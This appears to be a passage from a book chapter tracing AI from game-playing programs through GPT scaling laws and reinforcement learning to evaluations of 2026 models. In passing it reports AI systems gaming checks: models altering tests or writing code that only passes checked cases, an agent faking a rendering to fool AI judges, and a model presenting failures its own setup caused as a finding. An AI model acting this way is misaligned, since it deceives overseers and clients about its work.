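One experiment made it clearer how little a trained network might carry over from one version of a game to another. Researchers at the company Vicarious slightly changed Breakout, a game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, and tested programs on the new version without further training. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) compared A3C, a faster successor to DeepMind's Atari player, with a rival method that the researchers were promoting.

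A3C learned which action to take on each screen. A Schema Network instead learned rules of cause and effect, such as that hitting a brick of a certain color earns a point, and then planned backward from a reward to the actions that would produce it. If the layout changed but the rules didn't, it could make a new plan. The average scores on the altered games were:

| Change to the game | A3C, given the image | A3C, given the image and objects | Schema Network |
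|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on ordinary Breakout, so raising the paddle did not lower its score. In another experiment, the researchers trained it on ordinary Breakout alongside Progressive Networks, a version of A3C designed for transfer, and then trained both further with the wall in place. The Progressive Networks needed a lot of practice to adapt, while the Schema Network did not need to learn anything new.

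Kansky and colleagues favored A3C in some ways, averaging the best two of its five training runs but all five of their own system's. But they didn't report how well A3C played ordinary Breakout, so we can't tell from their table how much of its skill it lost. They also trained it on only 200,000 frames, compared with 50 million for each of DeepMind's Atari games, and its scores varied widely from game to game. It might have done better with better training.

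The Schema Network also had help. The researchers gave it a list of the objects in the image, so it didn't have to find them itself, and the games contained no randomness or uncertainty. A3C got much of the same information in one version of the test, which helped it with the raised paddle and the juggling but not with the other two changes. So the experiment is good evidence that a program can play a game without learning the rules behind it, but weaker evidence that Vicarious had found a method that would work outside simple games.

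### What people find easy

The roboticist Hans Moravec had described a related problem in *Mind Children* (1988). It was fairly easy to get computers to match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution, as Brooks did when he argued for starting with perception and movement. In Moravec's account, evolution has made people so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice how complicated these abilities are. Abstract reasoning feels hard because people are not very good at it, so a machine may not need to be very good at it to do better.

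The champion programs fit this pattern. A person moved the pieces for Deep Blue, and another placed the stones for AlphaGo. For Watson's match, IBM and the producers of *Jeopardy!* agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, such as one that asked contestants to name the bomber in a photograph. When Watson was tried at MD Anderson, the first big obstacle was reading messy notes, which hospital staff do routinely.

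The evolutionary explanation is hard to test, and a simpler one predicts much the same thing. Chess is easier for a machine because it has exact rules, a definite result, and positions that can be fully described in a few dozen symbols, while work in a kitchen has none of these advantages. Under either explanation, a machine's success at tasks people find hard is a poor guide to how it will do at tasks they find easy. The paradox was never a permanent limit, though. The Atari player already learned from raw pixels, if very simple ones.

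### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that a high score on a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In the extreme case, a program could play one game perfectly by looking up the best response to every possible situation in a table, yet be unable to play any other game.

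Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, the formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what a system has before it starts learning, and experience is what it gets while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system has already seen. If two systems reach the same skill on the same test, the one with fewer priors and less experience is more intelligent.

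| Program | What people built in | Experience | What a new task would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess rules, scoring terms from chess books, custom chips | Very little | A new scoring system and new chips |
| Watson | More than 100 language techniques and a large library | Thousands of old clues with answers | Weeks for similar questions, years for cancer care |
| Atari player | Network design, screen, controls and score | About 38 days of play per game | Training a new network |
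| AlphaZero | Network design, search method and rules | Tens of millions of games against itself | New rules and training a new network |

All four programs do badly, but in different ways. Deep Blue had enormous priors, while AlphaZero had much smaller ones and an enormous amount of experience. By comparison, a person who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. Watson's quick adaptation to TREC questions, which looks like the best result in the table, was only partly its own learning, because people did much of the adapting by adding components.

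The Schema Network is harder to classify. It needed only 100,000 frames of practice and kept its skill through several changes to the game, but it started with a list of objects. Human players also start with relevant knowledge, since even someone who has never seen Breakout has watched things bounce for years. For this reason, Chollet wanted to compare machines with people only when both start from similar knowledge.

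Chollet's exact definition of intelligence uses the lengths of computer programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it can't be calculated. His practical substitute was ARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve by memorization. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence.

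Chollet's definition seems about right, and it explains very well why a champion chess program's skill was of so little use elsewhere. It is less helpful to someone who only wants a machine that can do many jobs and doesn't mind how much training it took. If developers could train one system to do thousands of tasks, Chollet might still call it unintelligent, but it would be much more useful than Deep Blue.

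### What later systems took from them

A more favorable view is that these projects were valuable for the methods they produced and were never meant to become general themselves. DeepMind's work supports this view best. From AlphaGo to AlphaZero, each program relied less than the last on human knowledge of a particular game, so the research was moving toward generality even though each trained network was narrow.

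Developers also used some of this work in language models. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind used Atari games to test a way of training networks on people's judgments of their behavior, and developers later trained chatbots in a similar way. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said in 2023 that the company's new model, Gemini, would combine some strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with those of large language models. He had an interest in presenting the game research as worthwhile, but reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, did become a standard part of training large language models.

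IBM's Deep Blue and Watson seem to have contributed much less to general AI. Deep Blue's search method was already old, and its chips were useful only for chess. Watson's builders thought their framework for combining many algorithms would be a lasting contribution, but language models mostly replaced those algorithms with one large network.

Even DeepMind's methods supplied only part of what a general system needed. They worked when a computer could score each attempt and the program could practice millions of times, but most of what people do doesn't meet those conditions. Researchers still had to find a task that would teach a network about nearly everything else.

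## How did general-purpose models finally arrive?

That task turned out to be predicting the next word of ordinary text. DeepMind and OpenAI were both founded to build general intelligence, but they started with games rather than text.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, the former Webmind employee who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", wrote a doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed video games, and Mustafa Suleyman.

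DeepMind had even less to sell than Webmind, so its founders looked for investors who cared about building general-purpose AI. Early backers included Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In an online discussion titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, a commenter who is evidently Tallinn objects that the title overstates his role. His fund missed the first round, joined the next two and got about 1 percent of the company.

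One advantage of starting with games was that other people had designed them, so the researchers couldn't shape the tasks to suit their program. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported $400 million to $650 million, DeepMind's best-known result was an early version of its Atari-playing program.

The sale to Google solved DeepMind's funding problem. In 2019 DeepMind lost about £477 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

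### OpenAI and Universe

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. IBTimes' *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers* reports that OpenAI had secured $1 billion from backers such as Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services. But this was mostly pledges, and OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

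OpenAI's early attempt at generality was Universe, a software platform released in December 2016. The announcement, *Universe* (2016), says that existing game-playing programs were narrow partly because each was trained from scratch. OpenAI wanted a single agent to practice on a huge variety of tasks and use what it had learned to master new ones quickly.

Universe let an agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. The first release had about 1,000 environments, mostly simple browser games. It also had 80 small web tasks, from clicking a button to replying to a message in a simulated email program, and OpenAI was working on harder ones such as booking a flight. OpenAI's Jack Clark, in *Issue 19* of his newsletter (Clark, 2016), described the effort as a sign that competition in AI was moving from fixed datasets to environments and computation.

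The early results were modest. An agent learned the tennis-like game Pong in an hour and played it much better than people could at the same very high speed. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games. But on some of the web tasks, agents rarely earned a reward by chance, so OpenAI had to train them to imitate recordings of people.

Universe never produced the flexible agent it was meant to produce. The last change to its example agent was in April 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms' *universe-starter-agent*, and OpenAI directed users to a replacement, *Gym Retro*, which offered about 1,000 classic video games but no web tasks. OpenAI kept working on games for a while, and in 2019 its program beat the world champions at *Dota 2*, but the program could only play that game.

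Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on the web tasks, told Patel in a 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, that the whole field's focus on games had been "a misstep" and that Universe was "way too early". He said that an agent that presses keys at random almost never gets a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Suppose booking a flight takes ten correct actions in a row. An agent that knows nothing and has a 1 in 20 chance of getting each action right will succeed about once in ten trillion attempts. An agent that can already read the page and gets each action right 80 percent of the time will succeed about once in nine. Karpathy concluded that researchers had to build the language model first.

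This is hindsight, but later events support it. Developers eventually trained agents to use browsers, and they built those agents on top of language models.

### What a language model learns from

OpenAI had a much smaller project running at the same time. In April 2017, its *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reported on a network that had learned only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of the network's internal values tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Pleased and angry customers write different things, so tracking sentiment improved the network's predictions. With a simple classifier on top, the network beat the previous best score on a standard sentiment test, 91.8 percent to 90.2, and it could match older systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labeled examples.

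OpenAI then applied the same idea to far more varied text. Training a language model works like this:

1. Give the network the beginning of a piece of text.
2. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. Look up the token that actually came next and calculate the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave it. If the network gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. If it gave 0.5, the loss is only 0.69.
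4. Adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and go on to the next token.

To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The GPT models use a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. At each position in the text, the network calculates how relevant every earlier token is and draws information from the most relevant ones. To continue "The police arrested the demonstrators because they", for example, it can draw on both "police" and "demonstrators", however far back they are. A transformer can also process all the tokens in a training text at once, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text.

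The breadth comes from the text, not from training aimed at particular abilities. Knowing some geography helps to predict the word after "The capital of Mongolia is", and being able to add helps after "17 + 25 =". In the last chapter of a detective story, it helps to have worked out who did it. One measure of error covers all of these, so the developers don't need a separate program, score or set of examples for each.

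The text also contains the tasks themselves. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write that a system for one task has to estimate

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$$

while a general system has to estimate

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$$

because the same input calls for different outputs depending on what somebody wants. An English paragraph might need a translation or a summary. In earlier AI, a programmer usually built the task into the system. But people constantly describe tasks to each other in words, and the web is full of examples. Radford and colleagues found pages that quoted a French sentence and then explained it in English, and one where a man complained about the word "perfume" and said he preferred "parfum". A model that predicts such passages well has learned something about translation, and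 also about how people signal that a translation is coming.

They also argue that a model that predicted all text perfectly would get translation exercises right, because an exercise written out as text is a passage that ends with the answer. Predicting text is therefore a broad enough objective, but a real network may not get anywhere near perfect prediction. It might just memorize common phrases.

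One reason to expect the network to do more than memorize is that it doesn't have room for all the text. Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy's interviewer, estimated that one version of Meta's Llama 3 has only about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each token it was trained on. A method for adding takes up much less space than a list of sums, and it also works on sums that aren't in the list. The argument is plausible, but only tests can show how much of a model's performance comes from general methods.

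### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

The first GPT, from 2018, was only partly general. The same network was a good starting point for many tasks, but someone still had to collect labeled examples and retrain it for each one. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained it to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it separately for each task. It set new records on 9 of 12 tasks, often against programs designed specifically for them. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, it scored 86.5 percent, up from a previous best of 77.6.

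GPT-2 dropped the second step. It had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), more than ten times as many as the first GPT, and learned from about 8 million web pages. OpenAI chose pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted up, which was an easy way to find text that people considered worth reading. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls GPT-2's reading comprehension, translation and summarizing "rudimentary", which was fair. When it answered questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems without the 127,000 training examples they had learned from. It could also translate a little French, even though OpenAI had tried to remove all text that wasn't in English and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

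GPT-3, in 2020, was over a hundred times larger again, with 175 billion parameters. It trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some books and Wikipedia. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wanted to find out whether a model this big could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. In one of their tests, the model had to remove random symbols from the middle of a word. A short prompt of this kind might be:

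> r!i.v/e r = river
>
> c/a!n.d l.e = candle
>
> w.i!n/t e!r =

The prompt contains no instruction, but a document that has followed a pattern for two lines will probably follow it for a third, so a good predictor should give "winter" a high probability. The model's weights don't change at any point. If the next user's prompt contains three history questions with answers and a fourth without one, the same model will answer the fourth.

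| Test | Percent correct with no examples | With one example | With many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Spelling reversed words the right way round | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

College applicants had averaged 57 percent on the analogies. The trivia score matched or beat the scores of systems built for that test, including one that could look things up in 21 million documents.

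The symbols test is the best evidence that GPT-3 learned something from the prompt, because the model could hardly do the task from an instruction alone and such an odd exercise is unlikely to appear much in web text. For more ordinary tasks, the examples may only have helped it recognize something it had learned in training. The difference often doesn't matter in practice, but Brown and colleagues say they can't tell which happened.

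"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also tested whether GPT-3 could use invented words. One prompt defined a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "these crazy farduddles". It did less well with "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, and misspelled the past tense as "screeghed".

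Brown and colleagues had tried to remove their test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, which meant the model might have memorized the answers. Retraining would have cost too much, so they compared scores on questions that did and didn't overlap with the training text, and usually found very little difference. Of 2,000 three-digit additions, only 17 appeared in the training text, but GPT-3 got 80 percent of them right. Its wrong answers often came from not carrying a 1, which is the kind of error you'd expect if it was calculating the sums rather than recalling them.

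GPT-3 also scored close to 90 percent on a set of pronoun puzzles like the one about the police and the demonstrators, Douglas Lenat's favorite test of common sense. This result calls for more caution because 132 of the puzzles appeared in some form in the training text, though removing them lowered the score by only 2.6 percent. The model also had obvious gaps in its common sense, such as trouble with questions like whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

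By later standards GPT-3 was weak. It contradicted itself in long passages and scored close to chance on some tests of whether one sentence implies another. It also learned very inefficiently. A person who read eight hours a day for eighty years would need about 60 lifetimes to get through its training text. But this training happened only once, before anyone had chosen a task, and after that a new task could require as little as a few lines of typing. The General Problem Solver, Soar and AlphaZero had all required much more work from their programmers.

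### Scaling laws

OpenAI had some reason to expect that a bigger model would be better. A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many transformers of different sizes and found a simple relationship between the number of parameters *N* and the loss *L*:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N_c$ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, so the loss falls by about 16 percent. Doubling the number of parameters reduces it by about 5 percent.

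If a model's average loss is 3.0, it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5 percent. Making the model ten times larger reduces the loss by 16 percent, which raises that probability to about 8 percent. The reductions compound with each further tenfold increase, so the formula gives a total reduction of about 43 percent between a model the size of the first GPT and one the size of GPT-3.

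The formula holds only if the model has plenty of text and trains for long enough. The largest model that Kaplan and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion parameters, and they pointed out that the curve must eventually flatten, since no amount of training makes text completely predictable. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues tested how far the trend would continue. They extended it to a hundred times more computation and found only a slight departure from it.

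Developers could use the law to predict fairly well how much better a larger model would be at predicting text, but they had to build the model to find out what else it could do. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition right only about half the time, while the full model got all of it right.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of a bigger computing budget to train larger models, advice that turned out to be wrong. In their own results, adding data reduced the loss slightly faster than adding parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they still favored size because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss. For ten times the computation, they suggested a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Most developers then trained models of very different sizes on about 300 billion tokens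 each.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, redid the experiment at DeepMind with more than 400 models. They described the loss with a slightly different formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows, so enlarging the model without adding text leaves the third term unchanged. They found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, so ten times the computation should go toward a model about three times larger and about three times as much text.

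The earlier result went wrong partly for a technical reason. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to a model's weights as training proceeds, and this works best on a schedule matched to the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run and estimated the effect of shorter training from losses partway through, which made shorter runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Many of their models were also very small.

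DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about as much computation as training DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, which was four times larger but was trained on less than a quarter as many tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests and took less computation to run. On a broad exam covering school and professional subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, over 7 points more than Gopher.

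Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Later developers went well beyond 20. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. This is inefficient if you only count the cost of training. But a company that serves millions of users also pays each time it runs the model, so it can make sense to spend more on training a smaller one that costs less to run.

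### Reinforcement learning comes back

Brown and colleagues thought prediction alone would probably reach its limits, because it gives every token equal weight and a useful assistant has to do things, not just continue text. They suggested learning from people's judgments and adding reinforcement learning, and developers did both.

GPT-3 was trained to continue documents, so it might respond to a question with five more questions, as if the document were an exam. In 2022 OpenAI had people write good responses for the model to imitate, and then rank several of the model's responses. OpenAI trained a second network to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce responses that the second network scored highly. People preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3. The training mostly made the model's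 existing abilities much easier to use.

Training on problems with checkable answers went further. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method the following January. In outline:

1. Give the model a problem, such as a competition math question with a known answer.
2. Let it write several attempts, each with as much reasoning as it likes before the final answer.
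3. Have a program check the final answers.
4. Adjust the weights so that the successful attempts become more likely and the others less likely.

If the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in each attempt more or less likely by amounts that depend on these differences. Nobody has to identify which steps of the reasoning were good. Over many problems, habits such as checking a result or trying a different approach tend to appear in the successful attempts, so the model uses them more.

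DeepSeek applied this to a model that had learned only from text, with no human examples of how to reason. Its score on a difficult American math competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70. As training went on, the model wrote longer and longer reasoning.

If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. Universe had this problem. The order of training matters because a language model already trained on enough mathematical text can get some answers right when reinforcement learning begins.

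It is less clear how much of the resulting ability is new. Researchers at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that the original models, given hundreds of tries at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the trained versions. On that evidence, reinforcement learning mostly made models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. But the finding comes from fairly small training runs and may not apply to much longer ones. Reliability also matters a great deal for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish a twenty-step task about one time in eight, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about four times in five.

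Agents learn in much the same way. The model might get a software project with a bug and permission to read files, edit code and run commands. It acts, sees the result, and acts again, perhaps hundreds of times, and earns a reward if the project passes its tests at the end. By 2025 and 2026, the leading developers were training their models on large collections of such tasks, including ones that involve operating a web browser. Clark's remark about environments and computation looks much better now than it did in 2018, although the environments became useful only after a model had learned from the kind of fixed dataset he contrasted them with.

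By then, leading models typically learned language and general knowledge from predicting text, how to respond from human examples and judgments, and much of their skill at long reasoning and agent work from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had come to require a lot of computation. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said the model had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for predicting text.

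The method works best where a program can check the result, which is one reason models improved so quickly at mathematics and coding. For an essay or a business plan, developers often have another model grade the work against a list of criteria, but that grader is easier to fool. Even with code, a model may alter the test or write code that handles only the cases the test checks. Lenat had already run into this kind of problem with Eurisko.

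### Who paid

OpenAI's donations would not have covered this. In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a company under its control that could take money from investors but capped their profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high would matter only if the company became one of the most valuable in history, so it deterred few investors.

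Microsoft, whose cloud service already ran most of OpenAI's large experiments, invested $1 billion in the company that July. It also provided the computers OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In January 2023 it promised more, reportedly $10 billion.

Scaling laws probably made such requests easier to justify. OpenAI could show a series of models that had improved with more computation, along with a curve for estimating the next one's performance, whereas Ben Goertzel could only tell Webmind's investors that the engine was nearly finished. The curve was much better evidence than most founders of AI companies had ever had, though it didn't guarantee a profit or even a useful product.

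Unlike Webmind and Cycorp, OpenAI also had a product that didn't require much separate work for each customer. In June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 itself. One customer could use the model to draft advertisements and another to answer questions about a game, and each mostly just had to write a prompt. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let the public converse with a later model. When OpenAI improved its main model, it improved what it was selling to nearly everyone.

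OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, so investors were still covering much of the cost of its research. In October 2025 the company gave up the profit cap and reorganized as a more ordinary company, with Microsoft owning about 27 percent and the nonprofit about 26 percent.

DeepMind never had to find customers the way OpenAI did, but it ended up with a similar product. Google had invented the transformer but was slower than OpenAI to build a popular product on it. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. The combined group released the first Gemini model that December, and Google put it into its chatbot and began selling developers access to it.

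## Do the models of 2026 count as the general intelligence that was sought?

By December 2026 the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Each can write software, translate, analyze data or plan a course of study, and a user can switch it from one job to another by typing a request. Newell, Lenat and Goertzel never built anything close to this. The models do some intellectual work better than any person and other work worse than a competent new employee. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the models are generally intelligent.

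### The strongest results

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in theoretical computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem made of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies every condition. With *n* letters there are 2ⁿ choices. Older algorithms were faster than trying them all, but their running time still grew exponentially in the worst case, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could avoid this.

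The new algorithms take 2^o(*n*) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An algorithm taking 2^√*n* steps, for example, would need about a thousand steps for 100 letters, while trying every choice would take about 10³⁰. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

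Other fields have comparable results. Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. An Anthropic engineer gave it an empty folder and asked for an operating system. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with disk and network drivers, windows and an installer.

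The fastest change came on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 as a successor to François Chollet's colored-grid puzzles. It consists of small video games with no instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and those who use fewer actions score higher. At launch, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels.

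These scores depend heavily on the setup. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a version adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard version. The software company MindStudio suggests that the adapter matters because it can preserve a model's reasoning from one step to the next. People also keep their train of thought between moves, so the adapted version seems a fair test of what a model can do, but a poor way to compare it with models that lacked the adapter. ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

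### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a more general measure. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks, records how long they take, and runs the models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*. One way to write the curve is

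$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 27 hours and β is 1, the model would succeed on about 96 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of tasks that take just under seven hours, and half of 27-hour tasks.

The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best model's horizon at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

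A model can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human testers to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project and so take longer than an experienced employee. The original tasks were also self-contained, with answers that a program could check. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but of the tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third every time and another third never.

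METR also tried tasks that call for more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Success rates inside OpenAI are lower than METR's horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data like this that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work.

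Naam is right that nobody should read the chart as a forecast of how agents will perform in an office. By OpenAI's figures, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is closer to three hours than to 27. But METR gives much the same warning about its own chart, and progress on OpenAI's messier tasks was also fast. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23 percent in March.

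### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks that Epoch gave to six models in October, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders checked each result by hand against a list of what an employee's work would have to get right. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

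The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the score doesn't mean automation is 65 percent complete, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

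Among newer models tested in November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. They came closest on analyzing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

Many of the faults were failures of judgment. Models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to respond that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models, though its own setup had caused them. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple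 one. Models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much.

"None on any task" makes the result sound a little worse than it is. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain.

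A broader test produced similar results, though. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a client would accept the work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5 percent to 16.1 percent in about eight months, with Fable 5 scoring highest. Stronger models have come out since. The researchers also tried AI judges, which gave one AI a score almost three times too high. That AI had used an image generator to fake an attractive rendering of a building, and a judge could detect this only by opening the flawed 3D model.

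Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, found a milder form of the same weakness in Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, he describes asking it to find an unsolved research question and write a paper about it. It chose company registration fees and estimated that registrations rose about 17 percent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper was better than he'd expect from second-year doctoral students, but it ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Mowshowitz's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra is harsher: it can solve extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted.

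### Learning on the job, and doing the laundry

A new employee who makes mistakes like these will usually make fewer after six months. A language model's weights normally stay the same after its release, so it can apply earlier lessons only by rereading notes or past conversations. Epoch AI tested how well this works by having models repeatedly play a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that the models learned from experience.

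Later models may do better, but it's easy to confuse progress from one model to the next with learning by a single model. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty. An employee who improved that much would have done it through practice, but most of this improvement came from developers releasing better models.

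The models are further behind at physical work. In November the company Artificial Analysis used nine language models to direct a simulated humanoid robot. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models practiced each of ten tasks five times and could save instructions for themselves before a test with different room layouts and lighting.

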